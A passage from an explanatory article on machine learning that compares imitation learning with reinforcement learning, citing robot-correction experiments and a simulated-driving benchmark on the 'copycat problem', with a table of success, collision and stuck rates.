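In Guo and colleagues' experiments, operators also corrected the robot's mistakes as it made them. On a task of plugging connectors into sockets, two hours of corrections raised the success rate from 10 to 53 per cent. Retraining the large model with the same amount of human help raised it only to 20 per cent. Each figure comes from 30 attempts.

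Reinforcement learning uses a reward instead of an expert's answers. When a model learns from payouts in the lever game, its own left pulls are equally common whichever lever is correct, and only the payouts distinguish the two cases. The model can therefore earn more by switching levers after repeated failures.

*Exposing the Copycat Problem of Imitation-based Planner* (Zhou, Shi and Li, 2025) tested a combination of imitation and reinforcement learning on simulated driving. The benchmark keeps the first second of a real drive but gives the car new destinations, such as one that requires a left turn where the human driver went straight. A planner that only continues the car's earlier movement should then fail more often.

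| Planner and test | Reached the destination | Collided | Left the road | Got stuck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation, original destinations | 51.0% | 12.2% | 4.1% | 32.7% |
| Imitation, benchmark, most probable path | 20.6% | 13.8% | 4.3% | 61.3% |
| Imitation, benchmark, path closest to destination | 30.8% | 15.6% | 8.9% | 44.7% |
| Imitation and reinforcement learning, benchmark | 49.6% | 22.3% | 26.8% | 1.3% |

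The drop from 51.0 to 20.6 per cent is weak evidence of copying, because the imitation planner receives past movements and a map but not the destination. Even a planner with a perfect model of driving could not respond to a change of destination without that input. Choosing the predicted path closest to the destination makes the comparison fairer, but the planner still has to generate a suitable path without being given the destination.

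Reinforcement learning brought the success rate on the benchmark close to what imitation achieved with the original destinations. Part of the improvement probably comes from giving this version the destination as an input. The planner almost never got stuck, but it collided or left the road in 49.1 per cent of cases, twice as often as the better imitation planner. Zhou and colleagues had penalised both in the reward, and increasing the penalties did not solve the problem. Reinforcement learning alone reached the destination only 4.1 per cent of the time, so the combined planner still depended heavily on what it had learned by imitation.

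These benefits come from the results of the model's actions or from an expert's corrections. If a language model trains on its own earlier text without either, it also learns to predict its mistakes. Ortega and colleagues warn that adding a model's output to its training data in this way will confirm its delusions.
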